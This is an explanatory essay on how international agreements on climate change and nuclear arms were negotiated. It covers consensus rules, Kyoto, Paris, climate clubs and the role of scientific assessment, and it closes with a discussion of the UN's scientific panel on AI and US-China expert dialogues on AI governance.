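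The convention's duties depend on a country's wealth. Every party must publish an inventory of its emissions and a programme of measures to limit them. The industrialised countries, listed in Annex I, must also adopt policies to limit their emissions and report on them regularly, "with the aim of" returning to 1990 levels by 2000. This aim appears only as a phrase in a paragraph about reporting because the United States had opposed a binding target. The richest Annex I members must also pay developing countries' costs of compiling their reports. Under the convention, how much developing countries do will depend on the money and technology they receive, and ending poverty comes first for them.

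Diplomats call this principle "common but differentiated responsibilities". The argument for it was strong in 1992, because the rich countries had produced most of the emissions up to then. But the convention expressed it as a fixed list of countries, and changing a country's place on the list required that country's approval.

The negotiators knew that these commitments were weak, so they required the first annual conference to review whether the industrialised countries' duties were adequate, with a second review by the end of 1998. The convention took effect in March 1994, and at the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, governments agreed that the duties were inadequate. The required review had put emission limits on the agenda by a fixed date, as a framework convention is meant to do.

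### Consensus by default

The convention left the annual conference to write its own rules of procedure. UN bodies normally try for consensus and keep a majority vote as a last resort, and the draft rules allowed a two-thirds vote. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) traces the loss of that provision mainly to oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. They wanted to be able to block any protocol that cut emissions. American lobbyists with ties to fossil fuel and car companies advised these countries and passed notes to their delegates so openly that the chairman eventually barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

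The oil exporters had some help from donor countries, especially the United States and France, which insisted on consensus for decisions about money. The conference has never adopted its rules, but it applies the draft at every session, except for the rule on voting. Decisions need consensus because governments could not agree on any other way to make them. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement work under the same rules, according to a guide from SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme.

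The UN climate talks have no agreed definition of consensus. In 2010 the Mexican president of the conference overruled Bolivia, declaring that one delegation had no right of veto. In 2012 the chair ignored Russia's request to speak and declared an amendment adopted. In 2018 Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States stopped the conference from "welcoming" a scientific report. Whether objections block a decision depends on how many countries object, who they are and how much the chair is willing to risk.

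In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed introducing a voting rule by amending the convention, which requires a three-quarters majority, but too few governments supported them. Depledge concedes that consensus did not prevent Kyoto or Paris, but she says small groups of objectors have weakened or postponed countless decisions. Voting would probably have produced stronger declarations, but it would have helped less with binding limits, because a large emitter that lost a vote could still refuse to ratify the result.

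### Kyoto's targets

The Berlin conference launched talks on a new treaty and ruled out any new commitments in it for developing countries. After eight negotiating sessions, governments finished the text in Kyoto on 11 December 1997. Industrialised countries were together to cut their average emissions over 2008 to 2012 to at least 5% below 1990 levels.

Each country had its own target. The table shows these targets alongside the 1990 emission shares that determined when the treaty could take effect. Both come from a UN edition of *The Kyoto Protocol*. The European share is the sum of the then fifteen member states' shares.

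| Party | Allowed emissions, as % of 1990 | Share of industrialised countries' 1990 CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93 | 36.1% |
| European Community | 92 | 24.2% |
| Russia | 100 | 17.4% |
| Japan | 94 | 8.5% |
| Canada | 94 | 3.3% |
| Australia | 108 | 2.1% |

A target worked as a five-year budget. A country that emitted 1,000 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 94% of that level could emit 4,700 million tonnes over the five years, divided between the years as it liked. If it needed more, it could buy unused allowances from another industrialised country, or earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions elsewhere, including in developing countries.

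Governments set the targets by bargaining, not by formula. Australia won the right to increase its emissions. Russia's emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 because its industry had collapsed, so a target of 100 percent of its 1990 level required no cuts and left it with a large surplus of emission allowances to sell. No country could receive a new target without its written consent, so even the treaty's fixed limits depended on what each government would volunteer.

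### The American refusal and the seven-year wait

The US Senate passed *S. Res. 98* (1997) by 95 votes to none in July, before the Kyoto conference met. The resolution opposed any agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions without also scheduling limits for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The Berlin decision had already made the first condition impossible to meet, so American negotiators in Kyoto accepted a target they had little hope of getting through the Senate. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate for approval.

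George W. Bush ended US consideration of the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001), he opposed it because it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy. The objection about coverage was serious, even though some opponents of Kyoto would have rejected any climate treaty. The senators had expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of rich countries as early as 2015, and they did so about a decade sooner.

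The protocol could enter into force only when at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The negotiators had set the threshold low enough that no single country could block the treaty. Once the United States left, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for only 63.9% of those emissions, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia. When Australia also declined to ratify, Japan became indispensable too. Japan, Canada and Russia used their leverage in 2001 to win generous credits for the carbon that their forests absorb.

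Russia had little to lose under its Kyoto Protocol target, but it waited until 2004 to ratify. It also wanted European support for joining the World Trade Organization, and the European Union settled its terms for Russian membership in May 2004. Russia delivered its ratification in November, and the protocol took effect for 128 parties on 16 February 2005, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*.

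The seven-year delay also used up the time for planning a successor. The protocol required talks on targets for the years after 2012 to begin at least seven years before the first period ended, or by the end of 2005. Governments therefore began negotiating a second round of limits ten months after the treaty took effect and two years before the first round applied.

### Why Copenhagen produced no successor treaty

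In 2007 governments gave themselves until the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 to finish a new agreement. More than a hundred heads of state and government came and found a long draft full of square brackets, which mark wording that some party has not accepted.

The main obstacle was the dispute between the United States and the large developing countries. American negotiators would not accept legal limits that did not also apply to China, and Congress had passed no climate law to back their promises. China and India would not accept legal limits while their citizens were much poorer than Americans. Most developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto, which set binding targets only for rich countries, while Japan, Canada and Russia did not want new Kyoto targets without the United States and China. The talks ran on two tracks to accommodate these positions, one for Kyoto's parties and one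 for all countries, and each group waited for the other to move.

On the last night of the conference, Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. It recognised the 2°C limit, set a goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and invited countries to list their own targets. When it reached the full conference, six governments objected, some because so few countries had written it, so the conference could only "take note" of the text rather than adopt it.

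People at the time saw the conference as a disaster, and it did fail to replace Kyoto. Yet within two months the United States, China, India and Brazil had all submitted targets, which twelve years of argument over Kyoto had not achieved. The following year's conference in Cancún formally adopted most of the accord's contents. Nuclear negotiators had also reached narrow deals several times after broad ones failed. The climate deal was narrow in a different way, because it covered almost all emissions but did not legally require countries to cut them.

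The Kyoto Protocol continued alongside it for a few years. Governments adopted a second set of targets in 2012, but Japan and Russia declined to take any, and Canada left the protocol. The amendment containing these targets came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

### The Paris cycle

The Paris Agreement turned the pledges made after Copenhagen into a permanent four-step routine. This routine is a form of pledge and review, in which each state sets its own target and all targets are periodically compared and renewed.

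1. Every country submits a national pledge, formally a "nationally determined contribution". Each new pledge should go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition".
2. Every two years countries report their emissions and their progress in a common format, with more flexibility for poorer ones, and outside experts review the reports.
3. Every five years governments hold a global stocktake, which compares the world's total effort with the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and if possible to 1.5°C.
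4. Two years after each stocktake, countries submit new pledges that are supposed to take its findings into account.

The Paris Agreement legally requires each country to submit a pledge, report on it and pursue domestic measures intended to achieve it, but missing the pledge does not break the treaty. This distinction made American membership possible. On the last day of the Paris talks, the final draft stated that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide reduction targets. The Americans insisted on "should", because a new legal duty to cut emissions would probably have needed Senate approval. The secretariat read out the change as the correction of a typing error.

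The new design avoided the problem that had delayed Kyoto, and the agreement took effect less than eleven months after the Paris conference. Like Kyoto, it required ratification by 55 countries and a 55% share of emissions, this time of the whole world's, so the thresholds cannot explain the difference in speed. Paris was faster mostly because governments were ratifying targets they had written themselves. But because a US president could join the agreement without the Senate, a later president could leave it the same way. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined three months later and left again in January 2026.

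The stocktake is weaker than its place in the cycle suggests. It assesses all countries together, because many governments would not accept being judged individually. The first one ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call for countries to move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems and to triple renewable power by 2030, but it did not assign any country a share of this work. More than nine in ten countries then missed the February 2025 deadline for their next pledges.

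### China's pledges from 2009 to 2025

China is now the largest emitter, which makes it a good test of the pledge cycle's effects. It has submitted four pledges since the Copenhagen conference.

| Pledge made | For the year | Carbon dioxide per unit of GDP, compared with 2005 | Energy from non-fossil sources | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2020 | 40–45% lower | About 15% | No limit |
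| 2015 | 2030 | 60–65% lower | About 20% | Carbon dioxide to peak around 2030 |
| 2021 | 2030 | More than 65% lower | About 25% | Carbon dioxide to peak before 2030 |
| 2025 | 2035 | No new figure | More than 30% | All greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak |

China's 2009 pledge concerned carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. According to official figures, China cut its intensity by about 48% between 2005 and 2020, more than it had promised. But its economy more than tripled over those years, so its emissions still rose by well over half.

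In 2015 China added a date for its emissions to stop growing. In 2021 it made that date slightly earlier and promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030, a capacity it reached in 2024. In 2025 it made a pledge that its negotiators in Copenhagen would not have considered. This was China's first pledge to cut total emissions and its first to cover all greenhouse gases.

But the cut is small, and China will measure it from a peak whose year and level it has not stated. If emissions rise for a few more years, the level allowed in 2035 will rise too. Several outside analysts had argued for a cut of about 30%. China met an earlier target six years early and then set another cautious one, so it appears to be choosing targets it already expects to meet.

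It is hard to tell how much of the progress the Paris cycle caused. China's pledges closely follow its domestic five-year plans, and its interest in solar panels, batteries and cleaner air would have existed without any treaty. The cycle did have an effect, though probably a modest one, because it obliged China to publish a new pledge on a known date, and each pledge made it awkward to publish a weaker one later.

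### Theories of acting without a known destination

Negotiators often begin without agreeing on the end result. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined a group of arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Political scientists have tried to explain how such open-ended efforts can work and when they fail.

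The oldest of these theories comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who published "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" in 1959. Lindblom thought that nobody facing a complicated problem could follow the textbook advice to rank their goals, survey all the options and choose the best. Officials instead compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, and correct it later. People who disagree about goals can often agree on the next step, and Lindblom considered that agreement the practical test of a good policy.

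Lindblom's theory predicts that comprehensive plans will fail and that small steps will accumulate. Kyoto's troubles fit this prediction, and the climate convention fits it well, since governments agreed on reporting but not on what counted as dangerous. However, Lindblom assumed that officials could easily correct mistakes. Yehezkel Dror, a scholar of public policy, replied in 1964 that small adjustments are good enough only when existing policy is broadly satisfactory and the problem does not change much. Climate change meets neither condition, and governments cannot undo the emissions from a decade of delay.

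In "The Regime Complex for Climate Change" (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate governance as a regime complex, a loose set of overlapping agreements and organisations with no single authority over them. They argued that it would remain one because climate change is many problems, and governments have different interests in each and do not know what cooperation will cost. They expected attempts at one comprehensive treaty to stall. They also thought a regime complex could adapt more easily than a single treaty, provided its parts did not undercut each other.

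The record supports the prediction about structure, since even the early treaties divided up the work. The 1992 convention left out the gases that the ozone treaty already controlled, and Kyoto left emissions from aircraft and ships to the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, list development banks, city networks and investor coalitions among today's climate institutions, and expect AI governance to become similarly spread across many institutions.

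There is less support for the hope that separate forums will together cover the whole problem. Klein and Patrick warn that governments can choose the forum that suits them, and that no one is responsible for the gaps. Separate forums let countries make progress on one part of the problem while another is stuck, but a determined opponent can obstruct them in one forum after another. In shipping, for example, a global charge on emissions looked close to adoption in 2025, until the United States and Saudi Arabia led a successful effort to postpone the vote for a year.

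Charles Sabel and Victor wrote *Fixing the Climate* (2022) partly to explain why some of these efforts succeed. Their answer is experimentalist governance, in which governments set a broad, provisional goal, let companies and local regulators find out how to reach it, compare the results in detail and then revise the goal. Governments also need what Sabel and Victor call a penalty default, an outcome so unattractive that companies or countries would rather join the search than hold out. Their model is the ozone treaty, which had expert panels for each industry and restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined.

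California's rules for cars work in a similar way. In 1990 the state required that 2% of the cars large manufacturers sold in 1998 produce no exhaust emissions, rising to 10% in 2003. Regulators reviewed progress every two years, concluded that batteries were not ready and dropped the early quotas in 1996. They kept the general requirement and revised it many times. By 2023 more than a fifth of new cars in the state were electric. Chinese battery makers deserve much of the credit, but the companies subject to the quota also could not escape it just by declaring it impossible to meet. In 2025 Congress revoked California's permission to enforce its newest targets, which removed the penalty the arrangement depended on.

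On this theory, the Paris Agreement needs more than a provisional goal and a schedule for revising it. Its review is too general to show a steelmaker or a grid operator what to do, and countries that make little effort face no penalty. Sabel and Victor expect most of the useful learning to happen in particular industries, with global diplomacy following behind. Their account seems about right for the decade since Paris. The theory is less convincing as a general recipe, because they developed it largely by studying successes, and because the ozone negotiators dealt with a small number of chemical manufacturers.

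### Free riding and the climate club

Critics of the Paris Agreement think it avoids the central difficulty, which is that each country pays for its own cuts while the whole world shares the benefit. Every government therefore has a reason to free ride on other countries' cuts. If governments choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them, the critics say, they will mostly promise what they were going to do anyway.

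The economist William Nordhaus proposed an alternative in "Climate Clubs" (2015). Members of a club would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide, such as $25 a tonne, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its only purpose would be to make staying out more expensive than joining.

Suppose joining the club would cost a country $10 billion a year and it sells $500 billion of goods to members. A 3% tariff could cost it up to $15 billion, so it would do better to join. Each new member also makes the tariff more costly for those still outside. In Nordhaus's simulations, no ambitious coalition lasted without penalties, but small tariffs could hold a large coalition together at a moderate carbon price. At $100 a tonne, the club became very difficult to sustain.

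The simulations leave out most of the politics. A uniform tariff on outsiders would break world trade rules, as Nordhaus acknowledged, and large countries would probably retaliate. The club also needs several big economies to start it. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, launched a "Climate Club" in 2022, but it lacks the common carbon price and the tariff that Nordhaus proposed.

Defenders of pledges reply that binding targets did not stop free riding either. Under Kyoto, countries had to consent to their own targets, the United States stayed out, and Canada, far from meeting its limit, left after giving a year's notice. A treaty among sovereign states cannot be much stricter than its least willing important member will accept. Defenders also argue that many governments are willing to act if they can see others acting, and that published pledges and common reports make that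 possible. Some political scientists doubt that free riding explains much, because opposition from coal regions and motorists at home seems to hold governments back more than the fear that other countries will cheat.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested pledge and review in a laboratory experiment in 2016. Groups of students played for money and had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. In some groups, the players reviewed one another's pledges and contributions. The review raised pledges more than it raised the amounts players paid. Students playing for small sums are a poor substitute for governments, which have voters, industries and reputations built up over decades. Still, the result is much as the critics would expect, and China's cautious pledges are consistent with it.

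The defenders are right about participation. Nearly every country now has a published target, and it is difficult to imagine a club or a binding treaty achieving that by 2015. But they have not shown that review makes countries do much more than they would have done alone. Nordhaus and Sabel agree that cooperation needs some penalty but disagree about whether to settle the price in advance.

The European Union has begun to impose a limited carbon tariff. Since January 2026 its importers have owed a charge on the carbon emitted in making steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser and a few other goods, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, the charge depends on the carbon in each product, but it still gives exporters a reason to want a carbon price at home, where their own government would keep the revenue. Turkey, which sells a large part of its steel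 to Europe, passed a law for its own carbon market in 2025. The charge puts much less pressure on China or the United States, which use most of their steel and cement themselves.

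## What expert dialogue and scientific assessment contributed

Before governments can negotiate a limit, they need terms to define what they are limiting and some shared understanding of what causes the danger. Specialists supplied much of this for nuclear weapons and climate change, often years before official talks began. Scholars disagree about how much difference the specialists made, since governments that did not want a limit could usually ignore them.

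### How expert ideas reach governments

The best-known account comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who edited a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization* on what he called epistemic communities. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging evidence and policy aims, and whose advice governments use. Haas argued that these experts should withdraw from the debate when the evidence contradicts their beliefs, unlike lobbyists, who keep pressing for the same policy.

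In Haas's account, a new problem leaves ministers unsure what their country's interest is, so they ask specialists. The specialists explain what causes the problem, which narrows the choice of remedies. Some of them then take government posts and help write the instructions for negotiators. If the specialists' network has members in several countries, the delegations arrive with compatible ideas and can argue about amounts instead of definitions.

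Haas had seen this happen around the Mediterranean, where coastal states agreed on a plan to control pollution in 1975. The governments in which ecologists had gained official posts became the plan's strongest supporters. His theory implies that experts matter most when leaders are uncertain and the experts have access to government.

### Nuclear scientists before 1960

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project, led by James Franck, sent the War Department what became known as the Franck Report. The report argued that the physics could not stay secret and that Soviet scientists could repeat the work within a few years. It also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any later agreement on control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

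Four senior physicists advising the government, including Oppenheimer, replied within days that they knew of no demonstration likely to end the war. Franck's group was right about the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949. But American leaders in 1945 were fairly sure of what they wanted, and their more senior advisers disagreed with Franck.

Contact with Soviet scientists began in earnest twelve years later. In July 1957, following an appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, 22 scientists from ten countries, including three Soviets, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Participants at the Pugwash conferences spoke for themselves and met in private, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments. The Soviet participants needed official approval to travel, which made them less independent but more likely to have someone in Moscow to report to.

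On 1 July 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva for official talks on whether a test ban could be policed. After seven weeks, this Conference of Experts agreed on a design for a monitoring network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They thought it had a good chance of identifying explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the sites of doubtful events. The day after they finished, the United States offered to halt testing.

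The agreement did not last. In January 1959 the American delegation presented data from new underground tests showing that explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so more earthquakes would look like bombs. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that a bomb set off in a huge cavity might produce a signal 300 times weaker. Soviet scientists suspected that the Americans were looking for a way out of the agreement, and by the end of 1959 the two sides could not write a joint report.

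Another Geneva conference, on preventing surprise attacks, met in November 1958 and ended in less than six weeks without agreeing on an agenda. Western delegates wanted to discuss how to monitor missiles and aircraft, and the Soviet side wanted to discuss troops and nuclear weapons in Germany. The experts on nuclear testing had started with the same physics, but the delegates at this conference had no shared account of what made a surprise attack likely.

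### From a summer study to the ABM Treaty

American strategists discussed that problem in the summer of 1960. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, drew on those discussions for *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Earlier disarmament plans had treated fewer weapons as the goal. Schelling and Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for, which cutting weapons might or might not help achieve. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) traces this reasoning to Schelling's point that war is not zero-sum, so enemies can both gain from some outcomes.

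Suppose two countries each keep 100 bombers at ten airfields. Ten missiles could destroy either fleet, so in a crisis each side has a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war. If both move their weapons to submarines, that reason mostly disappears, though they may have more weapons than before.

The same reasoning made missile defences look dangerous. A country that wants 200 warheads to get through needs 400 if its rival's defences might stop half of them, and 800 if they might stop three quarters.

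In an article for Haas's 1992 issue, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the influence of these ideas on the ABM Treaty of 1972. Several of the strategists joined or advised Kennedy's government, including Jerome Wiesner, who became the president's science adviser. Others took the ideas to Soviet colleagues. At a Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued for limits on missile defence. The Soviet participants objected that defences protect people. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, made much the same objection to President Johnson in June 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

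In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista drew on interviews and newly opened archives and found that scientists such as Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov carried the argument from these meetings to Soviet officials. Few people could reach the Soviet leadership, but someone who did could change policy quickly. It was easier to get a hearing in Washington, but Congress, the armed services and several agencies could each obstruct a decision.

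Evangelista also traces contacts in the 1980s, when the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov advised Gorbachev and worked with American scientists on monitoring a test ban. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that missile cuts should not wait for a settlement on Reagan's defence plans. Two weeks later Gorbachev separated negotiations on intermediate-range missiles from that dispute. Sakharov may have influenced the decision, but Gorbachev's colleague Alexander Yakovlev was giving him similar advice.

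A sceptic could explain the ABM Treaty without the scientists. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and the American programme survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. Moscow had reason to fear that American engineers would build something better. On this view, both governments wanted to avoid a costly race, and the experts gave them a respectable way to explain that choice.

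The timing does not show whether expert arguments or cost and fear led to the treaty, since the Soviet Union was hearing those arguments in the same years that the American programme became a more serious threat. But cost and fear do not easily explain why the two governments agreed to leave their own populations exposed to attack, an idea that almost any official in 1955 would have found absurd. The experts probably shaped what the governments agreed to limit, while cost and fear had more influence on when they agreed. The treaty still came eight years after Udaipur, and the United States left it in 2002 despite opposition from most of the arms control community.

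### Protest and the norm against nuclear use

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives more credit to the public. In *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, published in three volumes between 1993 and 2003, he argues that leaders accepted limits largely because protest made unrestrained competition politically damaging.

His case is strongest for nuclear testing. Researchers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive component of fallout. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found an American campaign against testing, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev before the 1963 treaty. The protesters gave politicians a reason to pay attention to the measurements that scientists had given them.

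The protests of the 1980s had a less direct effect. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and huge crowds protested in Western Europe but did not stop American missiles from arriving the next year. But Reagan had proposed in 1981 to eliminate all such missiles, partly to calm European opinion. Some of his officials liked the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted its main terms in 1987, it was hard for Washington to reject a proposal it had made itself.

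Public feeling may also have restrained the use of nuclear weapons. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) examines American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Fear of retaliation does not fully explain American restraint in these wars, because the opponents had no nuclear weapons. In the early 1950s Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the public's special horror of the bomb and wanted to overcome it. By the Vietnam War, senior officials rarely gave serious thought to using it.

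Critics think "taboo" is too strong a word. T. V. Paul describes a tradition that leaders keep up partly to protect their reputations and avoid setting a precedent. In a 2015 survey, published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. Nearly 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians if the alternative was an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The norm probably restrains officials and military planners more than voters. It developed over a decade or two without a treaty banning nuclear use.

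### How the IPCC writes a report

Climate scientists also started with informal meetings. In October 1985 a group met in Villach, Austria, and advised governments to begin considering a treaty. American officials disagreed among themselves about the problem, and some who were wary of leaving the assessment to independent scientists favoured a body that governments would control. The IPCC, set up in 1988, has governments as its members. Its authors assess research that others have published, and the IPCC does none of its own.

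A report goes through four stages:

1. **Scoping.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, who draft an outline. All the member governments must approve it.
2. **Author selection.** Governments and observers nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. For the sixth assessment it chose 721 from 2,858 nominees. The IPCC does not pay them.
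3. **Review.** Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments comment again on the summary. The authors of the 2021 volume on physical science dealt with more than 78,000 comments.
4. **Approval.** Government delegates go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters, which the delegates may not rewrite.

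The IPCC's first assessment took less than two years. The sixth took almost seven and a half, from October 2015 to its final report in March 2023. In October 2025, more than two years into the seventh, governments still could not agree on when its main volumes were due. Some wanted them ready for the Paris Agreement's 2028 stocktake, while others said this would leave too little time for researchers in developing countries.

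Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which gives reluctant ones a chance to weaken the text. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought over the sentence on whether humans were affecting the climate. But a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dispute the science at the next negotiation. The IPCC also attaches probabilities to words, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, so delegates can debate policy without also debating what those terms mean.

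### Whether the climate scientists changed the outcome

If scientific certainty drove governments, firmer findings should have led to firmer agreements.

| IPCC report | Finding on human influence | A later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection probably at least a decade away | Framework convention, 1992 |
| 1995 | Evidence suggests "a discernible human influence" | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
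| 2001 | Likely caused most recent warming | Detailed rules for Kyoto, 2001 |
| 2007 | Very likely caused most recent warming | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 |
| 2013 | Extremely likely (at least 95%) the main cause | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the climate | Call to move away from fossil fuels, 2023 |

Governments agreed on legal caps on emissions when the evidence of human influence on the climate was still fairly weak, and had moved to voluntary targets by the time scientists were almost certain of it. Something other than scientific certainty must have determined how strict the agreements were.

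In 1994, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta offered a plausible explanation for countries' positions on acid rain and the ozone layer, based on how much damage each country faced and how much it would cost to cut emissions. Their approach also fits climate talks well. Oil exporters and low-lying islands had the same IPCC report in 1990 but took opposite positions, as their interests would suggest.

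But governments knew about much of the expected damage only because scientists had calculated it. Island states formed a negotiating alliance in 1990 largely because of projected sea-level rise. The IPCC's influence is also easier to see in goals than in obligations. Its 2018 report, which governments had requested in Paris, found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Within three years most large economies had adopted a net-zero date, though many had no adequate plan to meet it. Haas argued in 2004 that governments controlled the IPCC too tightly for it to have the influence his theory described.

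Each government's interests therefore seem to have determined how much it would give up, more clearly in climate talks than in nuclear ones. But the experts contributed more than wording. Without them, governments would not have agreed on a temperature goal, and probably would not have had a climate treaty as early as 1992.

### Two scientific assessments of AI

The first international assessment for AI governance began at Bletchley, where, according to Klein and Patrick, the 28 countries present commissioned an expert "State of the Science" report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the work, and an interim version appeared six months later, in May 2024. The full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. A second edition appeared in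 February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what to publish, so no government can hold up the report over its wording.

The UN panel has a wider membership and a formal mandate. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on their appointment and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the US delegate called the panel and the associated Global Dialogue an overreach of the UN's authority. Two American and two Chinese experts nevertheless serve on the panel in a personal capacity.

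The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) in July. The panel concluded that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems do not yet exist. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence about whether any of them work. Its central worry was an "evidence dilemma," in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late for it to be useful.

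Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, and his colleagues presented the findings at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue does not negotiate limits but lets governments and others compare practices and discuss cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had told governments beforehand, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026, speech text). The next session is in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026, notice).

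The UN's AI panel can work quickly because governments do not approve its findings, but for the same reason governments have not committed themselves to those findings. The delegations present must agree to an IPCC summary, whereas the United States opposed even the appointment of the AI panel. Governments' consent can be temporary, however. In January 2026, the US government announced that it was withdrawing from the IPCC too.

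The panel's mandate also excludes military AI. Fujimoto and Benz argue that diplomats are unprepared for it because nobody has properly defined the new problems, and they want AI researchers to take the lead in defining them. The diplomats they describe are in a similar situation to the delegates who tried to discuss surprise attack in 1958.

Experts on AI also depend more on private companies. The scientists who built the first nuclear weapons worked for governments, and climate researchers mostly use public data. The UN panel found that AI developers largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Experts who use those results in an assessment may draw independent conclusions, but from evidence the developers selected.

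### Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts Track 2, or Track 1.5 when officials also attend privately. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one such dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In 2024 the participants published agreed explanations of a first set of AI terms. The surprise-attack conference lacked this kind of work on shared terms.

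Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in England in October 2023. At its meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had also held private talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

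Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, wants more people from AI companies in such meetings, alongside specialists in nuclear policy. He accepts the usual objections that governments do not control AI as they controlled nuclear weapons and that no reliable tools exist for checking compliance, but replies that nuclear specialists still know how rivals build norms.

It is hard to show that these talks have changed policy. Participants had discussed keeping AI out of nuclear command before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but both militaries already had good reasons to want that. In September 2026, about three years after the safety dialogues began, the two governments agreed to an official dialogue on advanced AI. That is fast compared with the eight years after Udaipur. Evangelista's research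 suggests that the influence of such talks depends partly on whether participants can reach the people who decide. Outsiders know little about the Chinese participants' access, and the American participants' access changes with each administration.

### Whether yearly reports can keep up

The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If doubling takes *d* months and an assessment takes *t* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during the assessment.

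| Time for one assessment | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (UN *Preliminary Report*) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year (a yearly report) | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 5 years (Stanford's AI100 study) | 380 times | 33,000 times |

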